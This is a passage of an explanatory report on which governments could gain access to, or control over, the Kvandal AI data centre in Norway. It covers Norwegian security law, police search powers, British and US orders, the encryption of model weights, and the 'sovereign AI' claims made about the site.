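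If Kvandal's owner were a designated company and these rules applied, a deal like Nscale's move from 50% to 100% of the joint venture would need approval. A loan might also need approval if its terms let lenders block important decisions, because that can count as significant influence. A separate investment control act is also planned. According to BAHR's *Update on coming changes to Norwegian FDI rules and regimes*, it would cover whole sectors instead of individually designated companies, and BAHR expected a consultation in spring 2026.

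The government's broadest power is section 2-5 of the Security Act, which applies with or without designation. It lets the government make "necessary decisions" to prevent an activity that poses a "not insignificant risk" to national security interests, even if the activity is otherwise legal. The government used this power in March 2021 to stop the sale of the engine maker Bergen Engines to a company owned by Russia's Transmashholding. Wikborg Rein noted that one reason was the location of Bergen Engines' property next to defence installations. Bjerkvik has an army camp, Elvegårdsmoen, so a buyer of the data centre with similar Russian ties could expect the same treatment. Section 2-5 also seems broad enough to cover an order to switch off the machines.

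#### Search and seizure

Norwegian police can search premises and seize evidence when they reasonably suspect an offence that carries a prison sentence. They normally need a court's permission, but prosecutors can authorise an urgent search. The police can also order anyone who deals with a computer system to provide the information needed to get into it.

Nscale's staff at Kvandal could let the police in, identify the right rack and hand over the passwords they had, but not a key that only Microsoft held. If the police removed the servers, they would get only chips with nothing in memory and encrypted drives.

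Norwegian police might be able to get the key even if it were kept abroad. In 2019 Norway's Supreme Court allowed police investigating the music service Tidal to search data on foreign servers through the company's systems in Oslo. The police could try something similar with Microsoft's Norwegian subsidiary, but only if someone there had access to the key, and staff at a local sales office probably don't.

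### British and American orders

Britain can act through Nscale's English parent. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover of a British AI company, even one with most of its data centres abroad. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they can require some communications companies to be able to remove encryption, but only encryption applied by those companies or on their behalf. It is uncertain how far the 2016 act would apply to Nscale's machines in Norway. Even if it applied to them, Nscale could not remove Microsoft's encryption.

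The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Microsoft would therefore have to respond to a valid order for a customer's files at Kvandal, though it could challenge the order in court. The act doesn't itself require a company to decrypt anything. If OpenAI alone held the key to its files, Microsoft could provide them only in encrypted form.

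The US government would hardly need Kvandal to get OpenAI's model weights, because OpenAI is an American company and presumably keeps copies in the United States. The act matters more for European customers who use Azure at Kvandal. A US order could also apply directly to Nscale, because it has large operations in several American states.

| Who receives the order | Who could most easily issue it | Probable result |
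|---|---|---|
| Nscale | Norway, or Britain through the parent | Encrypted drives or a shutdown |
| Nordscale | Norway | Entry to the buildings or a shutdown |
| Microsoft | United States | Readable weights, unless only OpenAI has the key |
| OpenAI | United States | Readable weights, probably from a copy elsewhere |

If Nscale managed the keys, or Microsoft left an unencrypted copy on a drive, an order to Nscale could also produce readable weights.

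It is unsettled whether a government could force Nvidia to sign a malicious update. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

### Is this "sovereign" European computing?

Kvandal is sovereign in that it is on Norwegian soil and under Norwegian law, but Norwegians and other Europeans would not control the AI services running there. Its promoters used "sovereign" loosely. OpenAI wrote at the launch that it would explore ways to help with "Norway's sovereign AI goals", and that projects like this one could "provide sovereign compute capacity". Skadden, the law firm that advised Aker, described the site in *Aker ASA To Launch AI Facility With Nscale and OpenAI* as intended for "sovereign AI workloads across Europe" and fully aligned with European rules.

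The argument for the claim is that Norwegian authorities can inspect the site, fine its operator and block a hostile buyer, none of which they could do with a data centre in Texas. Norway also applies the EU's data protection rules through the European Economic Area. Many of the staff will also be local, Nordkraft owns almost half of the company that manages the buildings, and Aker is a large shareholder in Nscale.

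The site has a British owner, an American customer and American chips, which may give foreign governments some power over it. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's approval, though he said this had never happened. The same presumably applies to data at Kvandal. The US government could also restrict chip exports or tell Microsoft to stop serving a particular customer.

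Even Nscale's description as British is open to question. Computer Weekly found that four of its seven directors lived in the US, two in the UK and one in Australia. The board has since changed, and where directors live matters less legally than where the company is registered. The article criticised the British government's description of Nscale as a national success, not the claim about Norway.

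The Norwegian Government has a stricter standard for its most sensitive needs. It wants the country's civil and military defence system to have data centre capacity "under national technical and legal control", with authorised staff. Kvandal partly meets the legal requirement, but it fails the technical one if Microsoft runs the servers from abroad and holds the encryption keys.

In a crisis, Nkom can order data centre operators to keep their services running with staff and technical systems in Norway. Nscale and Nordscale could probably keep the power and cooling on, but whether Azure would still work without Microsoft's systems abroad depends on how Microsoft sets up the site. The government is looking into whether Norway needs more data centres with Norwegian majority owners. Kvandal had a Norwegian majority owner until October 2025, before Nscale became a partner.
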